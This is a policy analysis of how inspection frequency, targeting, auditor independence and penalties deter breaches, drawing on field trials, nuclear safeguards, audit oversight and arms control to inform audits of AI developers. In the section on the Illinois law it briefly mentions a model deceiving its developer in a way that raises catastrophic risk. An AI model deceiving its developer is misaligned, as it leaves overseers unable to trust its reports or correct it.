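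Imperfect reasoning can help or hurt the inspector. In these simulations, randomness pulls the rates of both theft and inspection toward 50%. The equilibrium breach rate in the running example is only 5%, so similar errors would raise it.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), which covers an experiment of the same design and size, finds that people learn only slowly in inspection games. A developer with two or three major releases a year would have few chances to learn how often inspectors come, so an inspector that raises its inspection rate should publish the new rate rather than wait for developers to notice. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) finds that a simple model of imperfect reasoning also explains why Harrington's scheme had a less sharp effect in the laboratory than predicted.

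In 2014, Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman, Martin Sefton and Ailko van der Veen compared fines with bonuses in a game where an employer can pay to check whether a worker has made an effort. The employer keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes checking more profitable. Workers should therefore shirk less in equilibrium, and fines did reduce shirking in the experiment.

Researchers can also run the game with AI models as the players. In the coding experiments of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, adjusting the rewards throughout training reduced invented answers on programming tests by up to 52%. These experiments tested a training method, so they are weak evidence about how companies respond to penalties.

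### How often to inspect

Participants in laboratory experiments risk only a few euros, but *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports a trial with larger sums, in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants of about $8,800 each. The state audit agency usually audited about 4% of such projects. After the grants had gone out but before construction began, 283 villages learned that the agency would certainly audit them. Olken randomly selected whole subdistricts for these audits, because officials in other villages nearby might have heard about them and expected to be audited too.

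To measure theft without relying on the auditors, engineers dug sample holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft, then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with what the village said it had spent.

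About 28% of road spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points. The estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 points, depending on the statistical method and whether they include smaller works such as culverts, and the lowest could be due to chance. Increasing the chance of an audit 25-fold therefore reduced the missing money by less than a third.

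The threat of an audit, rather than an audit itself, seems to have reduced the amount missing. Some villages in the audit group received an extra audit during construction, while the rest saw no auditors until the engineers had finished measuring. The amount missing was about the same in both.

A Danish trial that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011 also tested threats of audits. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The next year it sent letters to a random selection from both halves, warning some that an audit was certain and others that they had a 50% chance of one. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, and the threat of a certain audit had a larger effect than the threat of a 50% chance. The audits and letters made no difference to income that employers and banks had already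 reported, because hardly anyone had hidden it.

AI inspectors could make the same distinction. Cloud companies can report how much computing power a developer rented, but usually only the developer knows whether it finished a safety test. More frequent inspections would probably add little to what cloud records already show, so they should focus on the safety tests.

Studies of workplace inspections measure the effect of a visit rather than the threat of one. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the safety regulator had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that it had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no harm to employment, sales or business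 survival.

The regulator chose its targets at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as moderate.

The same team later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran among 13,251 dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4% over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger figure of 9%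 over five years, or 2.4 fewer injuries per inspection.

The longer period may explain some of the difference. Within the next three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery, and the lower estimate is not adjusted for this. Even on that estimate, an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented.

Neither figure measures the effect of a higher inspection probability. Workplaces in the comparison groups could also expect an inspection some day, so any deterrent effect of that prospect was present in both groups. In testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) acknowledges that the method cannot measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. The Indonesian and Danish trials are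 therefore better evidence on the deterrence condition.

Levine also testified that the researchers took injury data from insurance claims rather than from the logs that companies keep for the regulator, because inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Similarly, if incident reports rise after an AI inspectorate's first inspections, developers may be recording more incidents without having more of them.

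The timing of inspections matters as well as their number. Many US air pollution monitors run only one day in six, on dates that the government publishes in advance. In a 2021 study, Eric Zou used satellite images to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The study was not a randomised trial, but weather does not follow a six-day cycle, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is small partly because the satellites measured all the pollution in an area, including sources that nobody could easily switch off for a day. A developer can stop a forbidden experiment for a day much more easily than a town can stop its traffic.

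### Random inspections or the inspector's choice

In a trial published in 2018 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat inspected a random half of 960 industrial plants about twice as often as usual. These plants complied only slightly more than the rest. The regulator made the extra visits without regard to how much each plant polluted, and found fewer extreme polluters than on the visits it chose itself. The researchers estimated that inspections at the regulator's discretion reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

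This seems to conflict with the American results, where random inspections did reduce injuries. One reason is that OSHA drew only from workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, so it had already done much of the targeting before the draw. In Gujarat, the regulator mostly saved heavy penalties for extreme polluters. A visit to a plant slightly over the limit had few consequences, and random selection produced many such visits.

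The evidence from both countries supports targeting inspections. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many, and that number is much easier to predict. They could calculate this only because the lottery had sent inspectors to a wide range of workplaces, including ones that an official might have skipped.

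The Gujarat regulator could target its inspections well because it had dealt with the plants for years. A new AI inspectorate would have no such experience, and its officials might choose the developers that are easiest to visit or have the fewest connections in government. It should probably start with mostly random inspections and give its staff more discretion once it can compare the results of the inspections they choose with those of the random ones. Even then, it should keep a minimum share of random inspections.

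Complaints can also trigger inspections, and Olken's trial tested ways to encourage them. Some villages sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also handed out anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations reduced theft of wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not of building materials, which make up most of the cost. The forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them, because village leaders otherwise steered the forms to their supporters.

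AI developers' employees may likewise report unpaid overtime more readily than a shortened safety test, because they lose nothing personally when a test is shortened. A reporting channel that runs through the company's managers could fail in the same way as the forms that village leaders controlled.

Inspections can also discourage complaints. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's trial and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an announced audit and no effect in villages with one. A credible audit seems to have persuaded villagers that they could leave the monitoring to the auditors.

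The loss could be serious for an AI inspector that relies on tips. In the earlier example, adding random inspections of a quarter of tip-free periods raised the share of breaches caught from 32% to 44%. But if the prospect of those inspections cut the share of breaches that lead to a tip from 40% to 20%, the figure would drop back to

0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 32%.

The random inspections would then not increase the total number of breaches caught, although they would still catch some that no employee would have reported. Employees may react differently from villagers, because they often know things that an inspector would miss. An inspectorate could also tell employees how often tips have led to findings.

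### What happens after a finding

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in Indonesian villages that were certain to be audited. Olken concludes that the auditors could detect corruption but often couldn't prove it. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of these were breaches of procedure:

- in 50% of villages, officials had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly
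- in 38%, they had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers
- in 17%, receipts were missing.

A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft. Villages with worse administrative scores did have more money missing, but village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main punishment was public embarrassment, since the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

The deterrence condition should therefore count only breaches that lead to a penalty. Suppose an inspector of AI developers finds signs of 80% of breaches in the releases it inspects but can prove only a quarter of those. Only 20% of breaches in inspected releases then lead to a penalty. If the inspector checks every release, the penalty needed to deter a breach that earns $100 million is $500 million, compared with $125 million if it could prove every breach it detected. If it inspects a quarter of releases,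 the penalty must be $2 billion. A regulator could avoid such large penalties by making the missing record a breach in itself, with a penalty as large as the one for skipping the test.

Village heads had more to lose from an audit when an election was due within two years, and Olken's estimates imply that an audit would reduce missing spending in those villages to about 6%. This suggests that audits work better when a finding has serious consequences. However, Olken did not randomize the timing of elections, and villages with upcoming elections may have differed in other ways.

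Officials also changed how they profited from the projects. The auditors checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and project officials in audited villages hired more of their relatives. A developer that expects an inspector to count days of testing might likewise test for the promised 60 days but assign fewer or less experienced testers. The commitment should also cover staffing and methods where an inspector can check them.

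Penalties can also depend on a company's record. The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeated violators of air pollution rules as high-priority cases, with closer scrutiny and larger fines. In 2020, Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated a model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. In their simulation, pollution damage was 164% higher when fines did not depend on a plant's record. That policy has not been tried, so the figure depends on how well the model describes the plants.

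The result supports the basic idea of Harrington's scheme, that the threat of worse treatment later can make a modest fine now a stronger deterrent. Escalation also threatens firms with good records, because a first violation moves them closer to high-priority status. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Shimshack and Ward's finding that sanctions deter more when regulators aim them at firms that rarely offend.

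### Auditors whom the companies pay

An inspection cannot deter a breach that the inspector does not report. In Gujarat, large polluters had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions each year, so an auditor that reported the truth risked losing a customer. In a trial of this system published in 2013, Duflo and the same three colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

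For a random half of the 473 plants in the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction, and most of it came from the worst polluters.

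Suppose that an AI auditor finds 80% of breaches but hides half of those to keep its client. The effective detection rate is 40%. If the Gujarat reforms cut the share it hides by 80%, from 50% to 10%, the detection rate would rise to 72%. With a $500 million penalty, the inspection probability needed to deter a breach would fall from 50% to 28%.

The trial made several changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment would be harder in AI because qualified auditors are scarce. Central payment and repeated measurements don't need a large pool of auditors, so they are probably the easiest parts of any of these trials to copy.

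### A few large companies

Most of these trials studied hundreds or thousands of small organisations. The Californian workplaces had 34 employees on average. Small companies may not know every safety rule, and Levine notes that an inspection may have helped partly by informing them. A leading AI developer usually knows more about its own systems than the inspector does, so it would learn less from an inspection. It can also afford lawyers to contest a finding, which makes a penalty less certain.

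On the other hand, a large company can calculate the expected penalty more carefully than a student or a village official, so it may respond more sharply to changes in enforcement than the participants in Leipzig did. This would help the inspector only if the expected penalty is high enough. If it is too low, a company that calculates carefully will break its promise every time, whereas some of the students stayed honest.

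The small number of AI companies also makes trials difficult. Suppose an inspectorate wants to test whether a higher inspection rate halves the share of releases with a breach, from 5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, it would need about 900 releases at each inspection rate. With 20 releases a year in total, the trial would take 90 years. If the higher rate cut the share from 50% to 25%, 55 releases at each rate would be enough, and the trial would take five to six years.

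An inspectorate could speed this up by randomising within companies. If every release came with 20 separate commitments, the inspectorate could choose at random which ones to check more often and collect 400 observations a year. But a company that neglects one commitment is likely to neglect others, so these observations would provide less information than 400 independent ones. Staff who handle several commitments would also tell each other about the checks, as Olken feared village officials would.

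A second difference is the kind of harm. Injuries and air pollution are common enough to measure, and the researchers could do so without asking the inspectors or the companies. Nobody can count the AI disasters that inspections prevented. A trial of AI inspections could only measure whether developers kept their promises, and it would often have to rely on the inspectors it was testing. Repeated checks by a separate team, as in Gujarat, would give a better measure.

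Effects of this size are also less reassuring when one failure could be disastrous. A 9% drop in injuries is a good return on a $3,400 inspection, but a 9% drop in skipped safety tests would leave most of the danger in place. Even when audits were certain, 19% of road spending went missing. Across these trials, compliance was closest to complete for income that Danish employers and banks reported, which taxpayers had almost no chance to hide. Independent records, or a rule that blocks release until an inspector has confirmed the test, therefore look more promising for the most dangerous AI systems than raising the inspection rate alone.

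Finally, most of the inspectors in these trials had a clear standard to apply, such as the emissions limit for Indian plants. In Indonesia, where anyone could look up the price of gravel, officials did not inflate prices. They instead overstated quantities, which are harder to check once the gravel is in the road. AI inspectors can easily check a promise of 60 days of testing by comparing dates, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the testers looked hard enough for dangerous abilities. Inspectors who face that question may fill their reports with faults in the paperwork, as the Indonesian auditors did.

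## Inspection records in other industries and treaties

Nuclear power companies, large accounting firms and governments have dealt with inspectors for decades. Like leading AI developers, they are few and rich, and they guard their secrets.

Inspection records from other industries and treaties are harder to interpret than a trial, because nobody chose by lottery which industries or countries would have inspections. Strict inspection may go with good behaviour because it works, or with bad behaviour because legislators imposed it where they saw danger. The records also omit breaches that inspections deterred and breaches that inspectors missed. Suppose inspectors visit 100 sites and find breaches at two. If they detect 80% of breaches, 2.5% of the sites were in breach. If they detect only 10%, the share was 20%. The inspection record is the same in both cases, so accidents, defectors and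 leaks are often better evidence than years of clean reports.

| Regime | Routine frequency | What leads to extra scrutiny | Main consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| International nuclear safeguards | Depends on the state and the material | Discrepancies, signs of undeclared sites | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| US nuclear power plants | Resident inspectors, plus visits by specialists | Poor performance indicators, serious findings | More inspections, fines, shutdown |
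| US audit firms | Every year or at least every three years, by size | Risky clients, recurring faults | Published findings, with fines in separate proceedings |
| New START treaty | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | No separate trigger | The other side stops complying |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine visits to declared sites | Another member's demand | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN |

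### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It had agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

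The IAEA bases its inspections on the smallest breach that matters and the time a state would need to exploit it. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The agency's 2022 glossary estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to 12 months. Inspections therefore aim to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing (the quantity goal) and to notice a sudden removal soon enough (the timeliness goal).

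The quantity goal determines the number of bad items in the sampling rule. Suppose a store holds 200 fuel assemblies and a state would have to replace ten of them with dummies to obtain a significant quantity. The glossary gives a 50% chance of detecting gross defects as an example of how thorough a check might be. Inspectors would have to test about 13 assemblies to reach 50% and about 41 to reach 90%.

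In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. Even with monthly visits, a state that took uranium metal just after one visit could have finished components about three weeks before the next. Monthly visits can deter such a theft if the penalty is large, but inspectors can't rely on them to prevent it.

The agency follows several of the theory's prescriptions. It estimates how quickly each state could obtain weapons material by each route, and it inspects more often and more thoroughly where the route is short or the material sensitive. This resembles setting the inspection probability in proportion to the gain from a false report. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of its method to 45 states. Almost all of them could expect the same number of visits as before or fewer, and the agency is counting on better randomisation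 to keep the checks effective. Where conditions allow, it inspects at random times and at short notice, so that a state cannot borrow material from one facility to fill a gap at another during a visit.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system departs from the theory on penalties. The agency cannot fine anyone, and its board can only refer a state to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members may protect an ally. The agency also keeps its performance targets for each state in internal documents, so outsiders cannot check whether it meets them. Its glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

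The best-known inspection failures involved undeclared sites. Iraq concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors visited its declared facilities. The discovery of undeclared activities in the 1990s led the IAEA to draw up an additional protocol with wider rights of access, but 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force by mid-2025. In Iran, the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. More frequent visits to declared sites would have done little to expose either programme.

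Iran also shows that a one-month goal has no effect when a state stops admitting inspectors. Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or more than ten significant quantities, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. In January 2026 the agency warned that without reports and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material (IAEA, 2026). Field inspections stopped in February 2026, the agency's head told its board that June (IAEA, 2026).

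### Nuclear power plants

US nuclear plants, a model for proposals to station inspectors at AI developers, each have at least two resident inspectors, and specialists from regional offices make further visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the basic inspection programme at 2,012 hours per site a year, down from about 2,165 in 2000. In March 2026 the commission approved changes that keep the resident inspectors but, together with other recent and proposed changes, would cut these hours by 38%, to roughly 1,250.

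The NRC inspects plants with poor records more. Each plant reports performance indicators, such as its number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC rates these and its inspectors' findings as green, white, yellow or red. Any rating worse than green leads to additional inspections. Repeated or serious problems lead to more, and the NRC can eventually order the plant to shut down. This is similar to Harrington's watch list, but improves on it because extra inspections and a possible shutdown are costly even for a plant that has started to comply. Plants with good records still get the basic inspection programme, so they cannot escape inspection by reporting good indicators.

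The staff paper justifies the cut by pointing to better performance. Since 2000, the number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60%. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the system's first five years. The average yearly number of findings and indicators worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, though part of that decline came from changes in how the NRC rates security problems.

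Shutdowns and near-accidents are good evidence, and much stronger than inspection findings, because they do not depend on how hard inspectors look. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) also defends the cut on the ground that some inspections take many hours and produce very few findings. But an inspection that deters every breach produces no findings. The NRC is also changing its rules so that inspectors document fewer findings of very low significance, which will lower the count even if the plants do not improve.

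Past records also can't show what a 38% cut will do, because inspection hours stayed roughly constant while performance improved, according to an NRC vote record. The commission could have learned more by cutting hours at a random half of the plants first. Some effects can be calculated, however. The main engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year, so a lasting fault that only this inspection can find will go unnoticed for 18 months on average instead of six.

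Permanent inspectors can miss a large problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years with resident inspectors on site. The company had given the NRC misleading information about its own checks of the lid, which helped it delay a shutdown. The company later paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine and $28 million to settle a criminal case. The two-year shutdown cost it about $600 million, so most of the penalty F was lost business. The detection rate of 0.95 assumed earlier for a permanent team would be much too high for a fault of this kind.

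### Audit firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 such companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years, according to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* reports that its staff inspected over 230 firms and reviewed over 900 audits in 2024. The staff choose audits partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. The theory recommends this mixture of triggers and random checks.

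A fixed inspection cycle is less of a problem for audits than it would be for a 60-day test, because auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. But inspectors generally choose the most recent audits, so a small firm that has just been inspected can expect nobody to ever examine its work from the following year.

The penalties are weaker than the theory recommends. A published finding does not establish that the firm broke a rule, and any fine requires a separate case. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, which encourages repairs but does little to deter neglect. If a firm caught neglecting its controls pays only what it should have spent anyway, the penalty F equals the gain G, and the deterrence condition holds only when detection is certain.

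A firm that knows which of its audits will be inspected can prepare for the inspection. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and used them to review and improve the paperwork. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The scheme came to light because a KPMG partner reported it, not through the inspections.

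The latest audit inspection results show how little a falling number of findings can prove. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. It puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at one in 14,000. The firms may have improved, as the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, argues in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026).

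The commentary suggests that the inspector may have become more lenient, though it calls this explanation speculative. The government has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff, and the board can privately remove findings from draft reports. The published figures fit either better audits or a more lenient inspector, because they would also have fallen from 20% to 8% if audits had not changed and the board had removed three in every five findings. An AI inspectorate could avoid this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it removes and why.

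Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair now wants inspectors to use firms' own risk assessments when choosing audits to review. Firms know their clients well, so this could raise the detection rate. But it would also let a firm steer inspectors away from its worst work, which makes the share of audits chosen at random more important.

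### A quota of visits and a trigger nobody pulls

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and up to eight at places with only non-deployed ones, such as storage sites. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. If a tenth of a country's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten such counts would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

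A fixed quota encourages breaches once the inspector has used it up, as in von Stengel's model. The danger was smaller here because extra warheads would probably still have been in place when the next year's quota began. The two sides made 328 inspections, close to the maximum, before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. The quota therefore worked almost like a binding inspection rule, and neither side had to accuse the other to justify a visit.

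The only penalty for breaching New START was the other side's response. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia refused to let inspections resume in 2022, and a year after invading Ukraine it suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process. The United States responded by withholding its own data and inspections. Detection was certain because Russia breached the treaty openly, but the penalty was too small to deter it.

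The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member trigger a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the treaty's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, yet UN-backed investigators found its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Despite doubts about Syria's declaration, no member demanded a challenge inspection there.

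A state that demands an inspection of another state takes on risks that far outweigh the expense of the inspection. It may have to reveal intelligence sources, the accused state may retaliate with its own demand, and a clean result would embarrass the accuser. Even a guilty state may get a clean result, because it can shield sensitive areas and has several days before inspectors enter the site.

Suppose, in the running example, that catching a breach is worth $50 million to the accuser and that finding nothing costs it $50 million in lost standing, on top of the $2 million inspection. If x is the chance that the accusation is right, a demand is worth making only if

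0.8x × 50 ≥ 2 + (1 − 0.8x) × 50, in millions of dollars,

or x ≥ 65%. Without the embarrassment, 5% would be enough. An AI pact that let only governments or rival developers call for an inspection would probably have the same problem. If the inspectorate itself mixed visits prompted by tips with random ones, no visit would amount to an accusation. The mixture would also help to hide which employee had sent a tip.

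### Inspections that reveal too much

States may refuse inspections even when they have no breach to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that the other side can use what it learns to attack or to gain a lead. In their model, one state can secretly build weapons in each period at a cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. Inspectors notice the attempt with probability τ. If later periods count the same as the current one, the state keeps to a deal when

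(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × W − k,

where S is the value of the deal that the state would lose if found out and W is what it would gain from having the weapons. This is the deterrence condition again, with S as the penalty. The chance of discovery includes λ because a successful programme soon becomes known.

If λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 20 and W is 100, inspectors must notice at least 39% of attempts. If W is 200, they must notice 94%. Inspectors' access also has a ceiling, above which the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If inspectors can notice at most 60% of attempts without exceeding that ceiling, only the first deal is possible, however much both sides want the second.

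Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and US intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. An AI developer that keeps inspectors out may similarly be protecting a trade secret rather than hiding a violation. A rule that treats refusal as a breach is still reasonable, but only if the developer has a safe way to comply.

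Narrower inspections can sometimes make an agreement possible. Talks on banning intermediate-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, which the United States later came to see as too risky. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some commitments can be verified without any access. Between the world wars, the great powers could agree to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not aircraft or armies.

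Coe and Vaynman chose their cases partly for their variety, which makes the pattern more convincing. But nobody can test their claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if it had not feared for the regime's safety, and their model leaves out false alarms. They suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state complied, though the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust one.

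### When public bodies do the checking

The examples differ in who inspects. Government employees inspect nuclear plants, while private firms audit companies and a public board inspects those audit firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, to see which arrangement might suit advanced AI. It divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

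Public bodies do more of the auditing where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive and the information is sensitive. They also do more where a few companies dominate the market. In aviation, public bodies take part in every step of an audit. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under a public body's supervision. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They suggest that private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's answers.

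The comparison describes what governments do, not whether it works. With only nine cases, one unusual industry can change the pattern. Some of the measures are also crude. For example, the study uses the length of an industry's technical standards as a partial measure of how uncertain the risk is. Governments may also take over inspections because an industry is politically prominent, whether or not public inspectors are better at the job.

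Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit AI. The nuclear figures suggest that few of them would be inspecting at any one time. Inspecting each of five AI developers for the 2,012 hours a year that a nuclear site received before the cuts would take about 10,000 hours, or six full-time inspectors. Shavit's comparison with the IAEA also led to a modest estimate of the number of inspectors needed to count chips. Most of the staff would have to develop tests, analyse evidence and handle disputes, work that nuclear regulators have had decades to build up.

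## What current AI rules set for audits and penalties

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed safety laws for the most capable AI models, and six companies had signed a safety accord with the White House. Only the Illinois law requires regular audits, and only the EU can fine a developer more than a few million dollars for a single violation.

| Rule | Inspections | Main trigger for closer scrutiny | Largest fine |
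|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53 | None on a schedule | Incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None on a schedule | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
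| California SB 813 | Voluntary audits | None | None for going without an audit |
| EU AI Act | At the European Commission's discretion | Alerts from a panel of scientists | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Outside auditor, no set frequency | None | None |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

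The Illinois law sets how often audits must happen, so officials cannot drop them once everyone seems to comply. This makes it the closest thing in AI to a binding inspection rule.

The auditor mostly checks promises that the developer wrote itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If the framework promises 60 days of testing, for example, that promise becomes a legal duty. But the developer can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore reduce the promised testing to 40 days without breaking the law. Larger fines would give developers more reason to weaken their frameworks, so a regulator that raised fines would also need to set minimum content for the frameworks.

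The rules on auditors are fairly strict. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluters did in Gujarat before the reforms there. Even without result-based fees, it can hire a more agreeable auditor the following year.

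The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and state officials also receive the redacted copy. Only the attorney general can sue, and because of the redactions, the attorney general may know less than the auditor. Some breaches that auditors find may therefore never lead to a penalty.

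The law's triggers are based mainly on harm. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A skipped safety test is not an incident, so developers don't have to report it under the 72-hour rule. Employees can report it under the law's whistleblower protections, and members of the public can report incidents too. Officials must review incident reports from developers, but a report doesn't bring the next audit forward.

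### The other state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither requires audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), although Illinois modelled its law largely on them. Enforcement depends on what developers publish and report, and on what insiders reveal. One example is the allegation that OpenAI breached SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

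Both laws became milder before enactment. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, then agreed with the governor to cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. But Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and a federal law could override the state laws before the first Illinois audit takes place.

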